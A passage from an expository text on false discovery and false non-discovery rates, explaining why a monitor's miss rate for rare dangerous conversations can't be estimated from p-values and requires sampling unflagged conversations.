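None of these refinements limits misses. Genovese and Wasserman (2002), in *A Large-Sample Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, define the *false non-discovery rate* as the expected share of unflagged cases that are dangerous, with the share counted as zero if the monitor flags everything. They look for the cutoff that minimizes this rate while keeping the false discovery rate within its target.

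An operator who sees both the false discovery rate and the false non-discovery rate can judge how far to trust a flag and how far to trust its absence. But when dangerous conversations are rare, the false non-discovery rate is tiny even if the monitor misses all of them. In the million conversations, 100 of which are dangerous, a monitor that flags nothing has a false non-discovery rate of 0.01%. The monitor with a 10% target misses 70 of the 100 and has a rate of 0.007%.

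Craiu and Sun object that the false non-discovery rate can improve while detection gets worse. In their example, 100 of 1,000 tests have real effects, and an analysis with a 5% target misses 62 of them. They add another 1,000 tests with ten more real effects. The procedure becomes stricter and misses 78 of 110. The miss rate rises from 62% to 71%, but the false non-discovery rate falls from 6% to 4%. An operator could get the same apparent improvement by adding harmless traffic. Craiu and Sun therefore prefer to report the share of real effects missed, which they call the non-discovery rate.

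They estimate that share without labels. Harmless cases should have p-values above 0.5 half the time, so doubling the number of such p-values gives a rough count of harmless cases. The remaining cases are presumably real, and comparing their number with the number of discoveries shows how many the analysis missed. This works in genetics, where a third of the tests may have a real effect to find. In a million conversations, random variation alone gives the estimated harmless share a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the 0.01% prevalence of dangerous conversations. An operator monitoring for rare dangers therefore can't estimate the miss rate from the p-values, and still has to check a sample of unflagged conversations.
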